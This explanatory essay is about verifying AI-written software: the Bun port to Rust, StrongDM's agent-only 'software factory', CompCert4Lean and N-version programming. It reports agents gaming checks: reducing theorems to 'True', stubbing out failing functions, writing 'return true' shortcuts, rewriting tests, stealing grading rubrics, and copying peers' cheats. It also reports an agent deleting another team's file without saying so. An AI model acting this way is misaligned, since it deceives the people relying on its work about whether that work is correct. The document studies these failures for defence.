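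*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) came closer to doing without human-written tools. Claude wrote a small operating system and the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. GCC compiled the first version of these tools and could in principle have passed hidden faults on to them. After that, the tools compiled themselves. Monperrus counted 113 defects in the system, 45 of which produced no error message.

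One of these silent defects shows how an AI-written system can be internally consistent and still wrong. A faulty multiplication instruction made programs calculate the wrong positions in lists of data. The tests still passed because the programs stored and read the data at the same wrong positions. The defect became apparent only when a program tried to read a list that the Linux kernel had prepared and could not open its input file.

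Carlini's method offers some protection against such errors. In a kernel built partly with GCC, files compiled by the new compiler constantly exchange data with files compiled by GCC, so a mistake the new compiler makes consistently can still cause a failure. Mixing files from two AI-written compilers would give the same protection only if the compilers did not share the mistake.

A compiler can be checked by proof, without comparing it with another compiler. The C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but found no miscompilation in its 2011 development version after about six years of processor time.

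In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate CompCert and its proofs into Lean in about six weeks. Early on, the agents reduced 1,091 of the theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove and establishes nothing about the compiler. The translated files still built successfully. Other agents discovered the problem by comparing the translation with the human-written original. The finished version matched the original's intermediate code on all 18,807 programs compared at the higher optimisation setting.

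Agents wrote both the compiler and the testing system in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026). Each time the compiler transforms a program, it must produce a certificate that the new version is faithful to the old one. A separate checker, proved correct, accepts or rejects the certificate, and rejections exposed four defects. This check works even if every AI-written compiler makes the same mistakes, but it depends on a correct formal description of what programs in the language mean.

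## Bun, a large program that AI translated and an existing test suite judged

Carlini's agents wrote a new program and checked it against old ones. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner instead used Claude to translate an existing program, Bun. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Sumner started it in 2021 in a language called Zig, and by 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all of it into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 agents working at the peak. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result.

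Bun moved from Zig to Rust because of memory bugs. A Zig program has to release each piece of memory explicitly, and Bun's code often got this wrong. It sometimes used memory it had already released, which can crash a program or corrupt its data, and sometimes never released memory it no longer needed. Rust's compiler rejects most code that makes the first mistake, and Rust programs release most memory automatically.

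### One writer, two reviewers and a fixer

Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours working out how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Sumner wanted the Rust to follow the Zig almost line by line, so that people who knew the Zig code could maintain the Rust version. The agents tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Each change went through the same loop:

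1. One Claude session translated a file or fixed a fault.
2. Two or more other sessions looked for bugs and for reasons why the code would not work. They did nothing else.
3. A further session applied their corrections.

Sumner kept writing and reviewing separate because an author, human or AI, is biased toward getting its own code accepted. The reviewers were still the same model as the writer, so they may have missed the same errors.

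For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, when the compiler was reporting about 16,000 errors, the agents had instructions to get everything to compile and began replacing the functions that caused errors with stubs, which are functions that do nothing. The compiler could not have caught the stubs, because an empty function is legal Rust. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the agents had stopped writing stubs. The agents that reduced CompCert's theorems to "True" had taken a similar shortcut.

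### How old tests could judge new code

Programmers often write tests in the same language as the program so that the tests can call its functions directly. Translating such a program means translating the tests too, and an agent that misunderstands a function may repeat the mistake in its test. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun can run. A test has Bun do something, such as read a file or install a package, and checks the result, so the same test works whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust.

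On Debian, a version of Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests in 4,174 files and makes about 1.39 million checks. Some tests check for memory leaks, and others stress Bun, for example by starting about 10,000 processes. When the team first ran the whole suite on the Rust version on its test servers, 972 files failed, nearly a quarter of the total. Two days later 23 files failed, and a day and a half after that everything passed on Linux. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on Linux, macOS and Windows and he had checked by hand that the tests were actually running.

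Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests, but this does not rule out edits to tests. On Hacker News, a commenter called q3k pointed to a change in the port that added a short pause to a test. Such a pause may be a reasonable fix for a test that assumes particular timing, or it may hide a real fault.

The Rust version also failed at least one test because it improved on the old program. Whoever wrote the test had treated a limit of the old program as a requirement, so Bun had to report an error on a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep to pass. The Rust version needs less memory for this kind of work and read the file successfully.

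### Who wrote the tests

Part of the test suite is older than Bun's use of coding agents. A log from Buildkite, a service that runs tests, shows that around January 2025 one test file for Bun's package installer already had 312 tests and 5,628 checks.

Another large part of the test suite comes from Node.js, the older and more widely used program for running JavaScript, which Bun is meant to replace without changes to users' code. Bun's developers have run Node's own tests on every change since version 1.2, released in early 2025. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner et al., 2026) reports that Bun passed 1,450 Node test files in version 1.2 and 3,743 in version 1.4. Of the 3,743, 1,517 were new since version 1.3, so that version must have passed about 2,226. If the suite's 4,174 files include these Node files, Node's contributors wrote about half or more of the files used to test the port. They may have written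 a much smaller share of the checks, since one file can hold a single test or hundreds. Bun's developers have also borrowed tests from Elysia, a separate project for building web servers, as a later Buildkite log shows.

AI wrote some of the remaining tests. By the time Bun was sold to Anthropic, a bot running Claude Code had more merged pull requests in Bun's repository than any human contributor, according to Bun's announcement. According to notes on a May 2026 talk, *Live coding session with Boris Cherny and Jarred Sumner*, the bot could not submit a fix without a test that failed on the previous version of Bun and passed on the repaired one.

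This rule excludes the harmful tests that Charoosaei and colleagues found to protect an existing fault, because those tests pass on the faulty version. The repair may still be wrong if the bot misread the user's bug report.

But who wrote the tests matters less for a translation than for a new program. The tests recorded what the Zig version did, so even one with a wrong expected result could reveal that the Rust version behaved differently. The greater danger was behaviour that no test covered.

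### Faults that got through

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. The team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of them looked like this:

```text
Zig:   assert(add_file(f) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)
```

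Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig adds the file in every build. Rust leaves the whole line out of the release build, the version that users get, so that build of Bun never added the file. In some projects this broke a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it. The debug build, which programmers use to find faults, still worked. The translation also looks faithful, so comparing the old and new code line by line is a poor way to find this kind of mistake.

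Another regression made Bun crash on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, whereas the Zig version had ignored the last byte. A third regression made the update command print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

In a fourth case, the translated code set the size of a storage block to 64 as a placeholder for 2,048, and neither the reviewers nor Sumner replaced it before the merge. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The placeholder resembled the stubs from the false start, but it worked well enough to pass every test.

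Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, the notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) labelled 15 of the bugs it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. In 1.4.0, downloads with a time limit of four seconds or less stopped too early. On Macs, Bun could not find some addresses on private company networks. A change to how Bun deletes folders affected a widely used database package, and programs that used the testcontainers package exited before connecting.

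It is hard to tell how many of the 15 regressions came from the translation, because the release also contained months of new features and more than 2,900 other fixes. Willison noted that the announcement played down the rewrite. At least one regression probably had another cause, because it affected lists that contain themselves, and JavaScript's lists are handled by JavaScriptCore, a separate C++ engine that the port did not translate. Ordinary updates also cause regressions. A day after 1.4.1, *Bun v1.4.2* (Dylan Conway, 2026) fixed two that 1.4.1 had introduced.

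By Sumner's count, the Rust version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Prisma, a database company, had seen memory leaks and lost connections on Bun 1.3 under real load, and these did not recur on the Rust version. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner writes that it starts faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change.

### Kelley's objection

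Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, answered Sumner's post a day later in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. Kelley (2026) points out that Sumner had justified the move with a long list of bugs in the Zig code, all of which the same test suite had missed. "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" Kelley asks. If the suite missed those bugs, passing it is weak evidence that a million lines nobody has reviewed are correct. Kelley also has an interest here, since the post follows a falling-out between the two projects.

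Kelley is right about the test suite. Each bug in the Zig version marks a gap in the tests, and a translation can add new bugs in the same gaps, as the 19 regressions confirm. The Rust code also began without the Zig code's years of use and bug reports, which provided evidence that no test suite contains.

However, Sumner did not rely on the test suite alone. Separate Claude sessions reviewed every line, and Sumner read much of the code alongside the Zig original. Jiacai Liu (2026) writes on a personal website that Claude reviewing Claude is not absurd in itself, but it means that no person has read the whole program. Liu also says that a test suite checks known behaviour on known paths, and can miss faults in error handling or in code that does several things at once.

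The bugs on Sumner's list are mostly of this sort. All 13 examples from the last Zig release concern memory or timing, and several occur only if one event interrupts another at the wrong moment. They are weak evidence that the suite checks everyday behaviour poorly, such as whether Bun reads a file correctly. But Sumner chose the examples to explain the move to Rust, so they may not be typical of Bun's bugs.

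### How much the compiler rules out

Sumner had already answered part of the objection in his post. Many of the bugs he listed involve using memory after releasing it, releasing it twice, or forgetting to release it when an error occurs. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects the first two and the language prevents most cases of the third. This check covers every line, including those that no test reaches, and doesn't depend on Claude.

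Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" where the compiler cannot verify how that code uses memory, for instance when it calls a library written in C. Bun's Rust code contains about 13,000 such marks, covering around 4 per cent of its lines. The blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars* reports that Bun had about 13 unsafe blocks per thousand lines at the time of the merge, compared with about seven in Deno, a similar program also written in Rust.

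A mistake in an unsafe block can undermine the code around it. Shortly after the merge, a user reported that Bun failed basic checks by Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and looks for memory errors that the compiler cannot detect. The team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code.

Liu also reports that Sumner admitted the compiler cannot prevent memory faults that occur when Bun runs a user's JavaScript halfway through a task. Five of Sumner's 13 examples are of this kind. In one, Bun recorded where a message was stored, then ran some of the user's code before sending it. That code could release the memory, and Bun would then send whatever was there instead.

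The compiler did not catch the four regressions described above either, because all were valid Rust that behaved differently from the Zig. Its checks therefore address Kelley's objection for a large class of memory faults, but they do little to show whether the translation is faithful.

### The old program as a reference

The old program helps reviewers check that the translation is faithful. Bun's reviewers could compare each Rust file with the Zig file it came from, whereas Carlini's agents had no original to translate. The Zig code gave the reviewers a complete description of what the new code should do, including the parts without tests. This comparison is a better answer to Kelley than the size of the test suite, although the assertion that vanished from the release build shows how two similar texts can mislead a reviewer.

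Running both versions on the same new inputs, known as differential testing, would avoid that weakness. It would probably have exposed the crash on odd-length text, since the Zig version read such files without trouble. Generating the inputs is not hard. Since the merge, the team has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, about 100 billion times on automatically generated input and made around 15 repairs as a result. Sumner writes that the team had also tested the Zig version with random programs around the clock. Kelley disputes this, saying Bun's developers told the Zig team they did no such testing.

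Checking a translation against the old program, whether by reading or running it, does not reveal a mistake that the translation copied. Along with the file-name limit, the agents carried over an error from the Zig code that could write one place past the end of a list. In the Zig release on Linux and macOS, this error would have overwritten other data without warning. Rust checks each position while the program runs, so it stopped Bun instead, which exposed the error.

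Most mistakes copied from the old version don't cause a crash, and finding them takes a reference independent of both versions. Node's tests provide one for the behaviour that Bun is supposed to share with Node. Bun 1.4 passed 1,517 of Node's test files that Bun 1.3 had not, and a perfect translation of 1.3 would still have failed them.

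## StrongDM, where AI writes the code, the test environment and the verdict

Bun's agents had an old program to copy and a partly human-written test suite. A three-person team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can use which systems in a company, set out to build new programs without either. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules, which are that people must not write code and must not review it. McCarthy co-founded StrongDM and led the team, whose work prompted Willison's question about how to prove that such software works.

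The team started in July 2025 and soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. Agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which makes a function return "yes" for every input. If the function checks who may open a database, it will then pass every test that tries only authorised users. An agent can also rewrite a test stored next to the code until it matches what the code does. The team therefore moved much of the checking to places the coding agents could not see or change.

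### From specification to verdict

Work begins with a specification, which the team calls a seed. It can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program, according to StrongDM's *The Principles*. The team has published one long seed as an example, for a coding agent called Attractor. It consists of three text files and no code. Users are supposed to give the files to their own coding agent, which writes the program.

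The next part is a set of scenarios, each describing from start to finish something a user wants to do. For StrongDM's kind of software, a scenario might describe an employee who leaves the company and must lose access to its Slack workspace. The team often keeps scenarios outside the code. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the examples that AI developers keep out of a model's training so they can test it on something new.

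StrongDM writes on its blog that people define what a system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. But a screenshot in McCarthy's post shows a tool for "synthetic scenario curation", which suggests that models draft the scenarios and people choose among them and edit them. A person who only picks from a list may not notice a missing case.

To run the scenarios, the team needed the services its software connects to. Thousands of trial runs an hour on the real Slack would exceed its usage limits and could look like an attack, so agents built imitations, called digital twins, of Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive, Google Sheets and Okta, a service that manages employees' logins. McCarthy writes that such copies were always possible but never worth the cost. In this case, cheap AI-written code gave testers a reference they would otherwise have lacked.

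The twins depend heavily on material from outside the team. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's full public documentation and had it write a program that responds to the same requests. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, added that the agents had to make each twin fully compatible with the most popular public client libraries. Programmers use these libraries to connect to the real service, so a twin that doesn't work with them is probably wrong.

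According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the last step in building a twin is to compare it with the real service until no more differences turn up. This is differential testing, with the real service as the reference. It is the strongest part of the method, because the behavior of a real service such as Slack doesn't depend on what the agents believe about it. But the comparison covers only the requests somebody thought to try, and the service can change afterwards.

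Finally, an AI judge looks at what happened in each run. The team replaced the usual pass or fail with a score it calls satisfaction, the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. One reason is that much of its software contains language models, which can respond differently each time. But an average can hide a serious fault. If the team ran 100 scenarios ten times each and 94 per cent of the runs were satisfactory, the 60 failures could be scattered, or they could all come from six scenarios that fail every time, perhaps including the one where the departing employee keeps access to Slack.

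### What a score of 94 per cent would mean

An AI judge makes mistakes in both directions, as AI detectors do, and the same correction applies. Suppose the judge finds 94 per cent of runs satisfactory, and that it accepts 99 per cent of good runs and 30 per cent of bad ones:

true share = (0.94 − 0.30) / (0.99 − 0.30) ≈ 0.93

Out of 1,000 runs, about 928 are good and 72 are bad. The judge accepts 918 of the good runs and 22 of the bad ones, which makes 940. The score is nearly right here because bad runs are rare and the judge catches most of them. A more lenient judge could give the same score to a much worse program:

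| Bad runs the judge accepts | True share of good runs if the score is 94% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 30% | 93% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 44% |

The team could not tell from the judge's verdicts which row it was in. If the judge also decided which runs were bad, it would by definition accept none of them, and the correction would return the judge's own score of 94 per cent. Somebody has to label a sample of runs another way, for example by reading them or by having a simple program try to log in to the Slack twin as the departed employee. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its AI review tool found in records of agents' work. That removes false accusations but does not show how many cases the tool missed.

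Testers can also plant known faults. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. The benchmark therefore builds shortcuts into its tasks, and a program can detect when an agent uses them. However, a judge may do better on planted faults than on the ones agents produce on their own.

Even a correct measurement of how often the judge accepts bad runs goes out of date as the agents improve the program. StrongDM's agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass, so they fix what the judge rejects and have no reason to fix what it accepts. In the example, suppose they repair the 50 bad runs that the judge rejected and leave the other 22. The program now has 978 good runs, and the judge accepts about 990 of the 1,000, including all 22 bad ones. Anyone who still assumed that the judge accepts 30 per cent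 of bad runs would calculate that all 1,000 runs were good.

### How often agents game their tests

AI researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a check without doing the task properly. The rate varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

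Gray Swan's definition covers more than gaming tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The percentages are therefore a better guide to how models compare than to how often a coding agent will fake a passing test.

Cheating rates also depend on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote Carlini's compiler. On an early version of one set of tasks, the model tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. Some of its methods were elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software, which matters here because hidden scenarios only work if the agents can't find them.

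Agents working in groups can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated, so Vaid did not need to rely on a judge's opinion alone.

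Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked code as "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

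An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected attempt had shown them working code for getting past the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cheating happens in ordinary projects.

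An inaccurate twin would put StrongDM's agents in much the same position as Vaid's. Suppose the real Slack keeps a departed employee's phone logged in for a while, but the twin logs it out at once. A program would then pass on the twin whether or not it ended the phone's session itself, though only a program that ends the session is right for the real Slack. If the twin instead rejected the request to end a session, the correct program would fail, and an agent could pass only by writing code that is wrong for the real Slack.

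In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), Navan Chauhan, one of the team's three members, recommends letting agents report that a bug does not exist or that a request makes no sense, because otherwise they invent work to do. Vaid's agents had such an option, and many cheated anyway.

### Hidden scenarios as an outside testing team

Willison defends the hidden scenarios by comparing them to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but works very well for ordinary software. The comparison holds for shortcuts, because neither a programmer nor an agent can write code that suits only the testers' cases without having seen them. Vaid similarly advises that a system should mark code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

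Hidden tests were less useful in another benchmark, *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared several ways of detecting the cheating. An AI judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and hidden tests added little. This suggests that StrongDM's judge could catch blatant cheating, but a program can also be wrong because the agent misunderstood what the user wanted.

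Outside testers help catch misunderstandings because they read the requirements for themselves. Hiding a scenario from the coding agent does not provide that independent reading. If a model misreads the Massachusetts clothing rule, the same mistake can end up in the program, the hidden scenario and the verdict. A person who checks the scenario against the state's guide would catch the mistake, so the reliability of the test depends heavily on how carefully the team reviews what the models draft.

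A human tester's assumptions and oversights differ from the programmer's. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects to the AI judge on the grounds that this difference shrinks when the same kind of model writes and evaluates the code. How much it shrinks depends on how often models make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure. The objection is weaker for the twins than for the judge, since the team compares the twins with the real services.

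### Who answers for the software

The Stanford commentary is mainly about responsibility. If access-control software fails because of an error that no person saw, the fault might lie with the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. The commentary argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. A seller could tell buyers that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it on replicas, and that it scored above a threshold. The commentary calls such disclosure "technically accurate and practically useless", because no standard defines a sufficient score and auditors have no method for checking one.

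It suggests that a seller could offer a warranty tied to satisfaction scores or to the accuracy of the twins, but adds that nobody has done so. Such a warranty would give the seller a financial reason to find out how many bad runs the judge accepts. Chauhan says engineers who use the method are "still on the hook for what ships."

### What became of the method

StrongDM now belongs to Delinea, which also sells access-control software. Delinea (2026) announced the agreement on 15 January, three weeks before McCarthy published the method, and completed the purchase on 5 March. Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico (2026), a maker of hardware security keys, announced a product for companies whose agents write software. It requires a person to use a physical key to approve risky steps, such as releasing a new version to customers. This records who gave permission, which addresses part of the concern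 raised in the Stanford commentary, but that person may not have read or understood the code.

Chauhan's follow-up, from May, is more cautious in tone than the original rules. Chauhan recommends starting with one narrow, tedious kind of task and having agents stop for a person's approval on risky changes. Each change should come with evidence, including a test that failed before the change and passed after it. Chauhan also warns that the checker may test the wrong thing, agents may learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user, and a twin may slowly drift from the real service.

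Neither McCarthy nor Chauhan gives a defect rate, a satisfaction score for a real product, or an error rate for the judge. The team did release about 32,000 lines of code for one program, CXDB, which stores agents' conversations, so outsiders can check that code for faults. Without figures, the main public evidence for the method is that its developers use it and that the demonstration impressed visitors such as Willison. The cost also makes the method harder to repeat. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, and Willison finds the approach far less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month per engineer.

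Other programmers have since argued for keeping some human review. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, advises people to read code where automatic checks are weakest or where a choice will affect how easy the program is to maintain.

*Software 2.0*, by the programmer Stannard, describes a project that skips most code review and has a firmer outside reference. Its program splits computer commands into their parts so that an AI assistant called Netclaw can tell which ones its user has already approved. Stannard checks the program against thousands of commands from Netclaw's logs. AI agents wrote these commands, but the program has to handle such commands in real use, and people's approvals show which ones Netclaw should let through. When Netclaw asks for permission it already has, or lets through a command it shouldn't, the case goes into the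 test collection. The whole collection runs in under a minute. Stannard says most software is much harder to check, and still recommends reading most AI-written code.

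## Do independently written programs fail on the same inputs?

In the 1970s, engineers proposing N-version programming were already asking how often programmers working separately make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. With three versions, the result is still right if only one version fails on a given input.

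If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they will fail together on only one input in a million. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its wing flaps and slats, and a railway system around Gothenburg turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to use the versions as oracles for one another, running two programs on thousands of cases and treating every answer they agreed on as correct, so that they wouldn't have to work out the expected results.

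### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program reads simulated radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. It returns 241 yes-or-no results, the last of which is whether to launch an interceptor.

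The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. They received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests in an earlier experiment. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

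Six of the programs never failed, and even the least reliable failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight did.

Some joint failures would happen by chance. If the versions fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

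A similar calculation gives P₁, the chance that exactly one program fails, so the chance of a joint failure, in which two or more fail, is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the programs failed independently, the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured would produce about 126 joint failures in a million inputs, a tenth of the number they observed. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and their threshold for rejecting independence was 2.33.

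Many of the shared mistakes were in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, which caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another. The first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which researchers had already corrected during an earlier experiment. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

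### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had used casual methods, that 200 tests were far too few, that the program was too small, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment with six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

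In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests. The average version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs. The only average failure rate the UCLA group published was 27 per cent, but the group may have chosen difficult inputs. UCLA's specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so its programmers had less room to differ.

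Their most important answer was that UCLA had counted identical faults when it should have counted failures on the same input. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, so a low number of identical faults doesn't show that failures are independent. The UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test for independence. A NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities did test for it, and also rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that project.

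Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that two versions that fail in different ways can't outvote a correct one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority still fails to do its job. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's distinction matters to a tester, who can see when two wrong answers differ. The distinction helps less in this experiment than it might elsewhere, because two programs that get the same yes-or-no question wrong give the same answer.

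The critics' point about size limits how far the result extends, and Knight and Leveson had said in their original paper that it might not apply to other programs. They also found that voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.07 per cent to 0.004 per cent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that people citing the experiment against N-version programming often omit this improvement. They add that reliability varied widely around the averages, and that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

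### Why separate work is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a mathematical model of how programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. The model assumes that some inputs are harder than others. Of all the programs that people might write from one specification, θ(x) is the share that fail on input x.

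Now pick two programs at random, without letting the first choice affect the second. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². In use the input varies as well, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

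E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when difficulty varies, the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers work in complete isolation.

The clothing tax shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 2 per cent of the shop's sales are items above $175, that half of all programmers misread the threshold rule, and that nobody makes any other mistake. The average program is then wrong on 1 per cent of sales. Two programs are both wrong, on average, on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of sales, or 1 in 200. If each program instead had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong on every sale, independently of the other, both would be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of sales, or 1 in 10,000.

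Programmers who work separately can't copy each other, but the rule is still just as hard to read. If the first programmer gets an item wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, because the error shows that the item was expensive.

Littlewood and colleagues note that θ(x) is almost impossible to measure for a new program, because that would take many separately written versions. AI makes this practical to try, but the result would show how hard each input is for the models that wrote the versions, which may differ from how hard it is for people. Researchers would also still need a reference to tell which versions had failed.

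### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions written by deliberately different methods, for example in different programming languages or with different ways of testing. Each method has its own hard inputs, so there are two functions, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both versions fail is

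E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to go wrong on the same inputs. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose the second programmer at the clothes shop starts from the worked example in the state's guide, and so never misreads the threshold. Half of the programmers who work this way instead make a rounding mistake, which affects a different 2 per cent of sales. Each version is still wrong on 1 per cent of sales on average, but the two are never wrong on the same sale.

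Real methods are unlikely to produce mistakes that separate so neatly. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that if the second method is much less reliable than the first, the lost reliability can outweigh the benefit of using a different method. Still, the model fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who did not find shared errors in unrelated compilers. Those compilers have different designs, so they are much more like programs written using two methods than programs written by two students with the same assignment.

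Separation also restricts useful communication. Airbus used different versions of the flight-control software on its A320, but Boeing decided against doing so on the 777 because it would have restricted conversations between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. A team that forbids its AI tester to communicate with its AI programmer faces the same tradeoff, since this prevents the tester from picking up the programmer's misreading but also from sharing a correct one.

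### The same specification, written by AI

N-version programming was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. It used five agent systems running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

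People shared mistakes as well, so the useful comparison is between the degrees of correlation. Two ways of measuring it on these experiments give opposite answers:

| | Knight and Leveson: 27 human versions | Ron and colleagues: 48 AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failures compared with chance | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| Average failures per million, one version | 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three versions voting | 40 | 131 |

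By the first measure, the AI-written programs were less correlated than the human-written ones. But that measure counts an input once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. At least two human-written programs failed on 1,255 inputs, and on 551 of those, exactly two failed. Among the AI-written programs, the number of pairs with identical failures implies that 16 failed on exactly the same 419 inputs.

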